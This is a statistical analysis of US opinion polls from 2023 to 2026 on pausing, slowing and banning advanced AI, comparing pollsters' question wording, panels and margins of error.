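Such a bias distorts a trend only if it changes between polls, for example because alarming news makes worried people more willing to take a survey about AI. Such a change is less likely to have affected the Reuters/Ipsos series. Most of its July questionnaire was about the president, the midterm elections and Iran, so people's views on AI probably had little effect on whether they took part.

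Careless and false answers are a particular concern in opt-in panels, where people may rush through surveys to collect rewards. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) excluded opt-in polls from his comparison of American surveys on AI because he was concerned about bias. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

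That example is extreme partly because the true figure is so low. Suppose 10% of respondents choose at random among "support", "oppose" and "not sure". An answer that 3% of people really hold will poll at about 6%, twice its true share. But if true support for a pause is 60%, measured support will be about 57%. Careless answers therefore distort rare opinions proportionally far more than popular ones, and they tend to lower measured support for a pause when a majority favors it.

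Random answers can still create a false trend if their share of the sample changes. In the same example, an increase from 5% to 20% would cut measured support from about 59% to 55% without anyone changing their mind.

Pollsters try to identify these respondents. The AI Policy Institute recruits through opt-in panels supplied by Cint and gives less weight to people who fail attention checks. In 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions with identical wording, and says the results "tracked closely". This is reassuring about Cint, but YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the comparison could not reveal a fault that both share.

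Randomly recruited people can still answer carelessly. AP-NORC discarded 83 interviews from its July 2026 survey and kept 1,165. It removed people who skipped at least half the questions, finished in less than a third of the median time, or gave the same answer all the way down every grid of questions.

### Differences between pollsters

Each pollster's panel, weighting and questionnaire can push its results consistently in one direction, which survey researchers call a house effect. Suppose, for illustration, that house effects have a standard deviation of three points. Two polls from different pollsters, each with a margin of error of 4.2 points, would then have to differ by about ten points before chance and house effects together became an unlikely explanation, compared with about six points for chance alone.

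Even one pollster's results can vary by more than sampling error when the context changes. Support for a pause under the original wording fell eight points between YouGov's two April 2023 polls, more than the margin of error for the difference, which was about seven points assuming a design effect of 1.8.

Methods also change during a series. Between July and August 2026, Ipsos updated the figures it uses to weight respondents by party. The effect on the AI question was probably tiny. In July, 38% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans saw AI's impact as negative, so shifting two percentage points of the sample from Republicans to Democrats would raise the national figure by 0.2 points.

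Changing the answer options has a much larger effect. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports that 57% of Americans told Ipsos in October 2026 that AI was bad for society. That was 18 points above the negative share in September's Reuters/Ipsos poll, but the October poll was for ABC News and *The Washington Post* and asked a different question. Lange describes the September respondents who chose neither a positive nor a negative answer as unsure or not answering. In May and July, the Reuters/Ipsos question offered "mix of positive and negative", and more than half of respondents chose it.

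### Many comparisons, one headline

When opinion hasn't changed, the usual test still gives a false positive 5% of the time. Someone who makes 20 independent comparisons therefore has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons between polls like the AI Policy Institute's, this raises the smallest significant change from about six points to nine.

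The institute's June 2026 report compares Democrats and Republicans on 15 measures. Its poll surveyed about 339 Republicans, and if it surveyed a similar number of Democrats, a gap between the parties would have to be nearly ten points to exceed sampling noise. Only one gap was that large, with Republicans 11 points more likely to support controls on exporting AI to adversaries. If the parties agreed on everything and the 15 measures were independent, chance would produce at least one such gap about half the time. The measures aren't independent, because the same people answered every question, but the gap still needs confirmation from another poll.

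The size of a change also depends on the starting year. According to Gallup (2026), the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The 2026 survey had more than 3,000 respondents, so the eight-point rise is too large to put down to chance. But the share was 40% in 2023, so a comparison starting that year would show almost no change.

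## Has American support for a temporary pause changed since 2023?

No pollster appears to have published results for the same pause question in two different years, so there is no direct measure of how American support has changed. The two most comparable polls found 69% support in April 2023 and 67% in summer 2025. Chance could explain a gap that small. But the two pollsters described different pauses, so support could have changed by several points even though the results are similar.

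A few weeks after YouGov first asked about a six-month pause, the Sentience Institute repeated the question in a survey described in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023). The next new polls came much later. *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), by Just Capital, an American organisation that promotes responsible business, has support for "pausing or slowing" AI as its lead finding. In September 2026, Data for Progress asked voters about a bill that combines a pause with a ban, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. The table lists these polls with the earlier ones, and a dash marks a missing figure.

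| Fieldwork | Pollster and sample | What respondents were asked about | Support | Oppose | Unsure or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov, 20,810 adults | "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", with the technology leaders' letter | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | YouGov, about 333 citizens | The same wording | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | YouGov, about 333 citizens | The same pause, with the letter and its critics | 60% | 20% | 20% |
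| 7–11 April 2023 | YouGov, about 333 citizens | The same pause, with no letter or arguments | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| 14 April 2023 | Elsey and Moss, 2,444 adults | A pause on some kinds of AI development, with "some" leaders for it and others against | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| May–July 2023 | Pauketat and colleagues, 1,099 adults | YouGov's wording of 3 April | 69% | – | – |
| May–July 2023 | Pauketat and colleagues, 1,099 adults | The same pause, with only the letter's critics | 66% | – | – |
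| July 2023 | AI Policy Institute, 1,001 voters | "a legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| 30 July–4 August 2025 | Verasight, 1,509 adults | "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", lasting "until stronger regulations are in place" | 67% | 16% | 17% |
| Published October 2025 | Future of Life Institute, 2,000 adults | An immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe | 64% | – | – |
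| 18 August 2026 | Just Capital, 1,000 adults | "pausing or slowing" AI so that each model release could be evaluated more carefully | 72% | – | – |
| September 2026 | Data for Progress, over 1,300 likely voters | A pause until guardrails are in place, together with a ban on superintelligence | Over two-thirds | – | – |

Only the "legally enforced" pause had less than 50% support. The polls date from spring and summer 2023 and from July 2025 onwards, so they would not show whether support dipped and recovered in between.

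### One question, three samples

The Sentience Institute began its AIMS survey in 2021 to track how Americans view AI, especially AI that might be sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences. It ran further main waves in 2023 and in November and December 2024. It asked the pause question in a supplement on AI safety, which it planned as a one-off and ran between May and July 2023.

The supplement's 1,099 respondents came from Ipsos's iSay panel, Dynata, Disqo and other online panels. The institute weighted them to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. The weighting reduced precision very little (the design effect was 1.02).

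Pauketat and colleagues repeated YouGov's question of 3 April word for word, including its mention of 1,000 technology leaders and their fear of "profound risks". *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports 69.1% support, almost identical to YouGov's 69%. For most agree/disagree questions, the researchers leave out people with no opinion, which raises the reported share, but they included them here, so the two figures are comparable. The match is still closer than expected, because chance alone could have separated the results by almost three points.

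Three samples answered the same question between April and July 2023. Support was 69% in the first, 61% in YouGov's follow-up a week later, and 69% in the third. The lower figure more likely reflects the follow-up's small sample and different question order than a real drop in support followed by a recovery. Because the two larger samples agree, 69% is a more reliable starting point than it seemed in April, at least for this wording and for people who join online panels.

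Pauketat and colleagues also tried a version that left out the technology leaders and mentioned only the letter's critics, who argued that AI research could "create enormous social and economic benefits". Support was 65.9%, three points lower. This should have been a harder test than YouGov's balanced version, which presented both sides. But Pauketat and colleagues do not mention randomly assigning respondents to one version or the other, so the same people may have answered both, and those who had already backed a pause may have wanted to stay consistent.

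### Why nobody has a later reading

YouGov has not published a repeat of its question about a six-month pause since April 2023. The original wording is out of date because it refers to a letter that technology leaders "recently signed". A pollster could replace "recently" with "in 2023" without changing the question much, but respondents might then wonder why a six-month pause was still under discussion.

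Pollsters could reuse the bare version of the question today without changes, since it doesn't mention a letter. But only about 333 people answered it, so its 57% result has a margin of error of roughly seven points, assuming a typical design effect. A new poll of 1,500 adults would have to differ from that result by about eight points to show a change. It would have to differ by only about three points from the 69% in YouGov's first poll, which had more than 20,000 respondents.

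So far, the later AIMS waves have not filled the gap. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports on the 2024 wave but gives no result for a pause. The nearest item in the main survey is about a ban on developing sentient AI. Among people with an opinion, support for the ban rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Each four-point rise is close to the margin of error for a difference between waves, while the eight-point rise over the whole period is about twice that margin. The sentient AI question is a poor substitute for a pause question, however, because people may oppose sentient AI to avoid creating something that can suffer, which is no reason to pause the development of chatbots.

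The institute ran another wave in 2025 "along with a supplement" (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*), but does not appear to have published results from either. If the supplement repeated the 2023 questions, it may contain the first direct measurement of change in support for a pause.

### A low starting point from Prolific

Support for a pause appears to have risen sharply compared with Elsey and Moss's 51%, but the 2024 AIMS wave gives a new reason to distrust that baseline. Elsey and Moss recruited through Prolific, and in 2024 the Sentience Institute gave the same questionnaire to 1,510 people from Prolific and 1,099 from its usual panels.

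The two samples gave significantly different answers to 82% of the questions. Prolific users saw less risk in AI, and 57% of them supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% on the usual panels. They were also more likely to have had a conversation with an AI or robot (64% compared with 29%). Neither this familiarity nor differences in age, sex, income and politics reliably explained the gap. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that it would be hard to correct Prolific results by adjusting for who took part.

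If Prolific users were also nine points less favourable to a pause in April 2023, Elsey and Moss's 51% would correspond to about 60% on other panels, which is what YouGov found when it presented both sides. This estimate is rough at best, because the nine-point gap comes from a different question asked a year and a half later. But it suggests that the choice of panel, as well as the more neutral wording, kept the 51% low. If so, much of the apparent rise to 67% would reflect differences between the polls rather than a change in public opinion.

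### What the Pulse tracker measures

Rethink Priorities did not repeat its pause question in Pulse, the larger survey it began in 2024 to track American attitudes to charitable giving and various causes, including AI. The first wave included 4,890 adults between July and September 2024, and the second included about 5,600 between February and April 2025.

Pulse respondents rate several statements about AI, on a scale from −3 to +3 in the second wave. The statement closest to a pause, which *Pulse 2024* calls the "AI risk" stance (Elsey and Moss, 2024), is that advanced AI could become a significant danger to humanity, so research, regulation or pauses in development are necessary. Someone who wants more research but no pause can agree with it as strongly as someone who wants every laboratory to stop. Respondents also don't choose one stance over the others, so Pulse cannot show what share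 of Americans would choose a pause.

In the second wave, 2,818 people rated the statements. The statement about danger averaged 1.2, and one in favour of accelerating AI development averaged −0.3. A statement about ethical problems such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy averaged 1.4, while a version that ranked those problems above more speculative harms averaged 1.0.

These averages had barely changed since the first wave. Agreement with acceleration rose very slightly, but Rethink Priorities still expected more than two-thirds of adults to agree more with the statements about risk than with acceleration. Views on AI risk therefore seem to have been stable between mid-2024 and early 2025, though that period is short and began more than a year after the open letter.

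Pulse has one question that goes back to 2023, on how much people worry in daily life about AI's effects. To measure the change, Rethink Priorities estimated how often a person from the later survey would report more worry than one from the earlier survey, with 50% meaning no difference. The figure was 59% when comparing early 2025 with April 2023, a modest rise in worry, but only 51% when comparing early 2025 with the 2024 wave. Most of the rise had therefore happened by mid-2024, during the period with no pause polls.

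Moss wrote in December 2024 that Rethink Priorities had wanted to run Pulse monthly, which would have shown how opinion responded to events such as new models, but that funding changes had made it quarterly. A third wave was due later in 2025, but no AI results from it appear to be public.

### From 69% to 67%

The best remaining comparison is between YouGov's first poll and Verasight's poll of summer 2025. Both asked adults nationwide whether they supported a pause, told them that people with relevant knowledge had called for one, and offered "not sure" as an answer. Verasight paid for its own survey, so no campaign group helped write the question. It recruits its panel through randomly chosen addresses, random text messages and targeted online advertising, whereas YouGov relies on volunteers.

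The next table compares the answers. The last column gives the margin of error for each difference. These margins assume a design effect of 1.8 for YouGov and use 1.5 for Verasight, the value implied by its published margin of error of 3.1 points.

| Answer | YouGov, April 2023 | Verasight, July–August 2025 | Difference | Margin for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 41% | 36.1% | −5 | ±3.1 |
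| Somewhat support | 28% | 30.6% | +3 | ±3.0 |
| All support | 69% | 66.7% | −2 | ±3.0 |
| All oppose | 13% | 16.3% | +3 | ±2.4 |
| Not sure | 18% | 16.9% | −1 | ±2.4 |

Total support was two points lower in 2025, which is within the margin of error. If the two questions were equivalent, the true change would lie between a fall of five points and a rise of one.

The other rows changed more. Strong support was five points lower in 2025, more than chance would readily explain. Opposition was about three points higher, which is borderline given YouGov's rounding. Among people who took a side, support went from 84% to 80%, or from about five supporters per opponent to about four. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that the public was nearly as favourable as before, but somewhat less strongly so.

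That reading holds only if the questions were equivalent, but they differed in at least three ways. YouGov described a pause on "some kinds of AI development", following a letter about work that companies were doing at the time. Verasight's pause covered only systems that can outperform humans at most tasks. Respondents in 2025 could support that pause without expecting to give up any product then on sale, which probably made it easier to accept.

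The length of the pause differed too. A six-month pause has a definite end, while a pause until regulations are stronger could last for years if Congress does nothing. That will have made the open-ended version harder for some people to support, but others may have preferred it because it gives the pause a purpose.

Finally, YouGov cited more than 1,000 technology leaders and quoted their warning, while Verasight mentioned only that "some experts" had proposed the idea. The weaker endorsement probably lowered support in 2025, and may partly explain why fewer people expressed strong support, since a vivid warning encourages emphatic answers. In YouGov's experiment, removing the letter altogether changed support by about four points, with a wide margin of error. Nobody has measured the effect of the other two differences.

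So the narrower target may have pushed support up by several points while the weaker endorsement pushed it down, and 69% and 67% could be close partly by coincidence. Differences between the pollsters' methods add more uncertainty. If each pollster has a house effect with a standard deviation of three points, the margin of error for the change grows from three points to about nine. The data would then fit anything from a fall of 11 points to a rise of six or seven, even before allowing for the wording.

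The comparison also depends on the starting point. Support rose six points from the 61% in YouGov's follow-up to Verasight's 67%, which is within the margin of error of nearly eight points for so small a sample. The AIMS replication supports the higher starting point, which suggests that support was roughly level. A collapse in support looks unlikely, since a different pollster found 64% support for another open-ended pause in the Future of Life Institute's poll a few months after Verasight's. These polls can't rule out a modest fall or rise.

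### The polls of 2026

Just Capital's 72% is the highest figure in the list, but it may not mean that support has grown since 2025. Just Capital surveyed an online, non-probability sample of 1,000 adults on a single day and gives no margin of error. Strong support was 36%, the same as in Verasight's poll, so the whole difference between the two polls is among people who "somewhat" support the proposal.

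The proposal itself is the most likely explanation for the five-point gap between Just Capital and Verasight. Just Capital's report mostly calls it a "pause" but describes the main result as support for "pausing or slowing" development. Slowing was more popular than pausing by 23 points in the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll and by nine in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, both larger than the gap between Just Capital and Verasight. The stated aim of evaluating each model more carefully would also have appealed to people who want safer products but don't object to the pace of research.

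When Just Capital asked supporters of a pause which concern they most wanted companies to address during it, 21% named data privacy and security, 20% named safety, loss of control or harm from AI, and 16% named the accuracy of AI output. Another 23% had no specific concern. So only a minority supported a pause mainly because of the "profound risks to society and humanity" cited in the 2023 letter, though YouGov did not ask its respondents the same question.

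Just Capital also asked about drawbacks of a pause that earlier polls had left out. Of all respondents, 40% said it would be a major problem if the United States lost its technological or military dominance during a pause, and 33% said the same about competition from Chinese models. So at least 12% supported pausing or slowing even though they considered the loss of dominance a major problem. The poll does not show how many people would have changed their minds if the question had mentioned these drawbacks first.

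The Data for Progress poll has a different problem, because its question covered two policies. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. More than two-thirds of likely voters agreed with the proposal. Some of them may have wanted only one of the two policies and accepted the other, so the result doesn't measure support for either one alone.

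Nine days after that poll came out, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted AI development slowed rather than halted. The two findings are compatible, because a pause like the one in the bill ends when the rules are ready, and people who reject a permanent halt may still accept a temporary one.

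## Do more Americans now want AI slowed down?

The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast has probably grown since mid-2023, but the polls don't show whether more Americans want it slowed. As with the pause, no pollster appears to have published answers to the same question about speed from two different years. Comparing headline figures from different pollsters gives conflicting results. One pair suggests that the share who think AI is moving too fast has risen by 15 points, while another suggests that support for slowing it has fallen by seven points. Leaving out people who took no side makes the rise smaller and turns the fall into a rise.

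### Starting points in 2023

In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 voters three questions about the speed of AI development for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI). AIPI's press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, reports that 72% preferred to slow development down and 8% preferred to speed it up. AI Impacts puts the opposition to slowing down at 12%, and lists the 8% under a different question, which offered a choice between going "slowly and deliberately" and speeding up. The press release probably paired the 72% with the wrong figure. It has at least one other error, since it gives the share of voters who think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in one place and 86% in another. Voters who wanted AI slowed outnumbered those who wanted it faster by six to one if 12% is right, or nine to one if 8% is right.

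Three questions in that poll measured support for caution. Support was lowest, at 62%, for AI progress being "stopped or significantly slowed" and highest, at 82%, for going slowly and deliberately. The same people answered all three questions, so neither a change in opinion nor sampling error can explain the 20-point range.

Other polls from 2023 widen the range further. Public First found 33% in favour of slowing AI. AI Impacts also lists a Data for Progress poll in which 56% agreed with a message in favour of slowing AI and 35% with a message against it. In an Ipsos poll, 75% said the bigger risk was "unchecked development of AI" and 21% said it was government regulation slowing AI down. A trend line starting in 2023 could begin anywhere from 33% to 82%, depending on the poll.

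The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey asked about the current pace of AI development. In the 2023 supplement that also asked about a pause, 48.9% of respondents said AI development was too fast, 30.0% said it was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 18.6% were not sure (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*). In the same survey, 71.0% supported government regulation that slows AI development and 71.3% supported public campaigns to slow it.

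Support for slowing AI was 22 points higher than the share who thought it was moving too fast. Some of that gap is probably because the pace result includes people who were unsure, whereas most of the survey's agree/disagree results leave out people with no opinion. Excluding those who were unsure, 60% thought development was too fast, which halves the gap. People's tendency to agree with statements may explain some of the rest, and some respondents may have found the pace acceptable but still welcomed rules that would slow it.

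### From 49% to 64% "too fast"

In the latest national poll on the pace of AI, by AP-NORC, 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast. The poll surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Compared with the 49% in AIMS, this looks like a rise of 15 points in three years.

Much of this rise comes from the answer options. In AIMS, 19% said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. Among respondents with a view, the share who said "too fast" was 60% in AIMS (48.9 ÷ 81.4) and 65% in AP-NORC, a rise of about five points. The margin of error for that difference is about four points, and a small systematic gap between the two pollsters' results could account for the whole rise.

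Two YouGov polls from 2026 allow a rough check on the assumption that unsure respondents would have divided in the same proportions as everyone else. On 9–11 May, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens how they felt about the pace at which AI was advancing, without offering "not sure" as an answer. 71% said it was moving too fast, 27% said the pace was right and 2% said it was too slow. Three weeks later, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 citizens whether AI was advancing "too quickly or too slowly" and offered "don't know". 65% said too quickly, 22% said about the right pace, 1% said too slowly and 12% didn't know.

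When "don't know" was an option, "too fast" was six points lower and "right pace" was five points lower, which suggests that the undecided came from the two groups in roughly equal numbers. If the unsure respondents in AIMS had split the same way, about 58% of that sample would have said "too fast" without a "don't know" option, slightly less than the 60% found by excluding them. This estimate is rough because the six-point difference has a margin of error of almost five points, so the AIMS figure could be anywhere from 51% to 65%, and because YouGov also changed the wording of the question.

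Because of these changes, the six-point drop in May 2026 should not be read as a fall in alarm about the pace of AI. YouGov's article on the later poll (YouGov, 2026) does not report a fall, and calls the earlier item only "a similar question". Neither that article nor YouGov's article on the 71% result (YouGov, 2026) cites a figure on pace from any previous year.

Two other organisations asked about pace in early 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults on 17–23 February, and 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,005 registered voters on 23–26 January, mostly by telephone, and 59% said the use of AI was moving too quickly in the United States. Fox News rounds its results, so the exact figure comes from RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table compares all six polls, and its last column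 excludes respondents without a view.

| Poll | Too fast | Right pace or "fine" | Too slow | Unsure | "Too fast" among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, May–July 2023 | 49% | 30% | 3% | 19% | 60% |
| Fox News, January 2026 | 59% | 33% | 6% | – | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | Not offered | 71% |
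| The Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – | 65% |

Since mid-2023, the share in the last column has risen by 15 points in Pew's polling but not in Fox News's. Sampling error is too small to explain this spread among polls taken within eight months of each other.

The wording may explain part of the difference. Fox News and AP-NORC both asked about AI in the United States, while Pew and YouGov asked about AI in general. People asked about one country may think of the rivals that could overtake it. That would fit the "too slow" responses, which made up 6% and 8% in the polls that mentioned the United States but only 1% or 2% in the others. Politics may also be a factor, at least for AP-NORC. President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown between YouGov's late-May poll, in which 66% of Republicans said "too quickly",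 and AP-NORC's September poll, in which 54% did.

Pew's poll and YouGov's late-May poll are the closest matches to AIMS, because all three asked about AI in general and let people say they were unsure. In Pew's sample 16% were unsure, compared with 19% in the AIMS sample, so the published figures are reasonably comparable without adjustment. They rose from 49% in AIMS to 63% in Pew's poll. The margin of error for that difference is three to four points, or about nine if each pollster also has a house effect with a standard deviation of three points. The 14-point rise is larger than both margins, as is the 16-point rise from AIMS to YouGov's 65%.

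This is the best evidence that more Americans now think AI is moving too fast, but it depends on a single survey from 2023. AIMS also offered the answer "It's fine", which may have appealed to people who would hesitate to call the pace "about right". The low starting figure is unlikely to be the result of an unusually relaxed sample, though. Support for a six-month pause in AIMS matched YouGov's, and when Anthis and colleagues repeated a YouGov question about AI ending the human race, 51.5% were concerned, compared with 46% in YouGov's own poll.

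Pew's long-running question on concern gives some reason for doubt. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in both August 2023 and June 2026. If many more people now think AI is moving too fast, general concern about AI has not risen with that view. Both findings can be right, because people whose feelings about AI haven't changed may still notice that it is advancing faster. The share who had heard or read a lot about AI also rose, from 33% in August 2023 to 48% in February 2026, though Pew dropped a short definition of AI from the question between those surveys.

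In a March poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast as expected and 8% slower. The result looks similar, but it does not belong in this comparison because people can be surprised by AI's pace without disapproving of it, and someone who had hoped for rapid progress could give the same answer as someone who feared it.

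### Would slowing AI be a good thing?

In the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). The most similar question from 2023 is AIPI's on whether it would be good to stop or significantly slow AI progress, which 62% favoured and 26% opposed. Support appears to have fallen by seven points.

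But opposition fell by half over the same period, because far more people in the later poll took neither side (32%, compared with 12% in 2023). The apparent change in support depends on how these people are counted.

| Treatment of people who took no side | AIPI, July 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted, as published | 62% | 55% | −7 |
| Divided equally between the sides | 68% | 71% | +3 |
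| Left out | 70% | 81% | +10 |

The margin of error for the change is a little over four points in both the top and bottom rows. The same two polls can therefore show both a fall and a rise too large to attribute to chance.

Leaving out undecided respondents makes the answer options more comparable, but the polls still asked about different proposals. AIPI asked voters about stopping AI as well as slowing it significantly, while Reuters and Ipsos asked adults only about slowing it. Some of the 26% who disagreed with AIPI's statement in 2023 probably objected to the word "stopped", since Americans preferred slowing AI to halting it in a September 2026 CBS News poll.

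AIPI's question about slower or faster development could be the starting point instead, since it didn't mention stopping. Among voters who took a side, 86% wanted AI slowed (72 ÷ 84). The drop from there to the 81% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is about five points, slightly more than the margin of error. If 8% wanted faster development, as AIPI's press release said, the starting figure would be 90% and the drop would be nine points.

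The 2026 result falls between two results that AIPI got from the same voters over four days in July 2023. Opinion may have stayed the same, but these results are also consistent with a moderate shift in either direction.

The timing of the Reuters/Ipsos poll makes the comparison harder still. Interviewing began five days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for companies to slow down, and 69% of respondents said they had followed news of major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Hearing this from the companies may have made a slowdown seem more reasonable, or it may have made people who distrust the companies suspicious of their motives or unsure what to think. Ipsos would have needed to ask the same question before September to measure the effect of these appeals.

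### Care or speed

Several of the largest recent majorities come from questions in which people choose between speed and something else they value. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that in the 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll, 77% said companies should take the time to get AI right, even if progress was slower, while 23% said they should move quickly and risk mistakes.

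In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December, about eight in ten favoured a careful approach that would manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In June 2026, 69% of likely voters preferred that the government focus on safety reviews of advanced models, and 19% preferred that it help American companies develop AI quickly, according to AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026). In September, Reuters and Ipsos asked whether safe and responsible development mattered more than keeping a lead over other countries, and 73% chose safe development while 23% chose keeping the lead.

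The table puts these results beside two from 2023.

| Poll | For caution | For speed or fewer limits | Caution among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2023: unchecked development or slowing by regulation as the bigger risk | 75% | 21% | 78% |
| AIPI, July 2023: go slowly and deliberately or speed up | 82% | 8% | 91% |
| Axios Harris, 2025: get AI right or move quickly | 77% | 23% | 77% |
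| Fox News, December 2025: careful or rapid development | About 80% | About 20% | About 80% |
| AIPI, June 2026: safety review or quick development | 69% | 19% | 78% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026: safety or keeping the lead | 73% | 23% | 76% |

Every figure in the last column is between 76% and 80%, except AIPI's 2023 result of 91%. The figures between 76% and 80% do not establish a steady trend, because the six questions were worded differently and the close agreement may be partly luck. Starting from the 91% would suggest a substantial fall. None of the comparisons is evidence that the preference for caution has grown.

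These questions also measure support for something milder than a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which asked the same people both kinds of question, 73% put safety first but only 55% thought slowing AI would be good. At least 18% of the sample therefore put safety first without endorsing a slowdown. Some of them may have believed that companies could make AI safe at the current speed.

The wording of the other polls is also ambiguous. AIPI described safety review as government checks for serious risks before release, without saying that development would slow. In the Fox News poll, voters chose a "careful" approach, which the headline described as going slow. The Axios Harris question did mention slower progress, but it paired the faster option with mistakes, which few people would want. The 77% therefore shows that most people would accept a slowdown to get AI right, but not necessarily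 that they want one for its own sake.

### Questions that pollsters could repeat

AIPI was best placed to track opinion over time, since it announced in 2023 that it would poll frequently on AI, but its later questions about speed changed with the policy debate. In December 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was in the news, it surveyed 1,222 people. *Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US* reports that respondents favoured, by two to one, the government making sure that companies don't go too fast when developing AI models.

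In December, about 67% of people who took a side, or two to one, wanted the government to control the pace of AI development, far below the 86% who had chosen slower development in July. The two questions were different, so the gap doesn't mean that support for slowing AI collapsed in five months. Some people who want AI slowed would rather leave the matter to companies, or doubt that officials could do it well. By June 2026, AIPI was asking about safety reviews, export controls and whistleblower protection.

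A pollster could ask voters today, in the same words AIPI used in July 2023, whether "we should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence." The question about the open letter's six-month pause, by contrast, is now dated. In AIPI's poll, 72% chose slowing down, with a margin of error of about three points. In a new poll of the same size and design, a result of roughly 77% or more would show a rise, and roughly 67% or less would show a fall.

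Pew's February 2026 question is the best baseline for measuring future changes in views about the pace of AI. With more than 5,000 randomly recruited respondents in each survey, a change of between two and three points would exceed sampling noise. The change would have to be nearly five points on YouGov's late-May question and about four on AP-NORC's. But repeating any of these 2026 questions could show only how opinion has changed since then, not how it changed in the three years after ChatGPT's release.

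## How many Americans would ban superintelligence?

In one 2025 survey, about three in ten Americans said nobody should ever build AI far more capable than people, and roughly another third would forbid it until someone shows that it is safe. In other polls, support for a ban on more capable AI has ranged from 21% to 64%, depending on which systems the ban covered, how long it would last and what respondents could choose instead.

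The table lists the main questions. The statement with 82% agreement did not mention a law.

| Poll | What nobody should build | For how long | Alternative offered | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, May–July 2023 | AI smarter than humans | Not stated | Disagreeing | 63% |
| AIMS, May–July 2023 | Data centres large enough to train such AI | Not stated | Disagreeing | 64% |
| AIMS, May–July 2023 | Sentient AI | Not stated | Disagreeing | About 70% |
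| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | Superhuman AI | Permanently | Several, including a conditional ban | 30% |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | Superhuman AI | Permanently, or until it is safe and controllable | Several, up to development at full speed | 64% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | AI smarter than humans | Until companies can show that they control it | Disagreeing | 82% |
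| AIPI, June 2026 | Any AI more powerful than today's | Until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Any AI more powerful than today's | Until research proves it safe | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

### Three bans in the AIMS survey

In the 2023 AIMS supplement, a survey of 1,099 people, the statement closest to superintelligence was "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". The Sentience Institute reports that 63% agreed. It also reports that 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems, and about 70% supported a global ban on developing sentient AI.

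Like most AIMS results, these percentages leave out people with no opinion. If a tenth of the sample had no opinion, 63% would become 57% of all adults. The percentages also include people who only "somewhat" agreed. Bullock and colleagues report averages on the survey's seven-point scale of 4.66 for the ban on smarter-than-human AI and 4.64 for the ban on data centres, slightly below the 4.90 for regulation to slow AI. Some of the lean towards a ban will be agreement bias, which can't be measured here because the survey included no reversed version of the ban statements.

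Banning large data centres is one way to enforce a ban on the AI that companies would train in them. Respondents supported the data-centre ban as much as a ban on the AI itself, although it would have to apply worldwide and would restrict construction as well as software. This suggests that most were judging the aim and gave little thought to how to achieve it.

The survey did not define artificial general intelligence, and respondents may have pictured different things. The median respondent expected it within two years and superintelligence within five, so many who supported a ban probably thought it would take effect soon.

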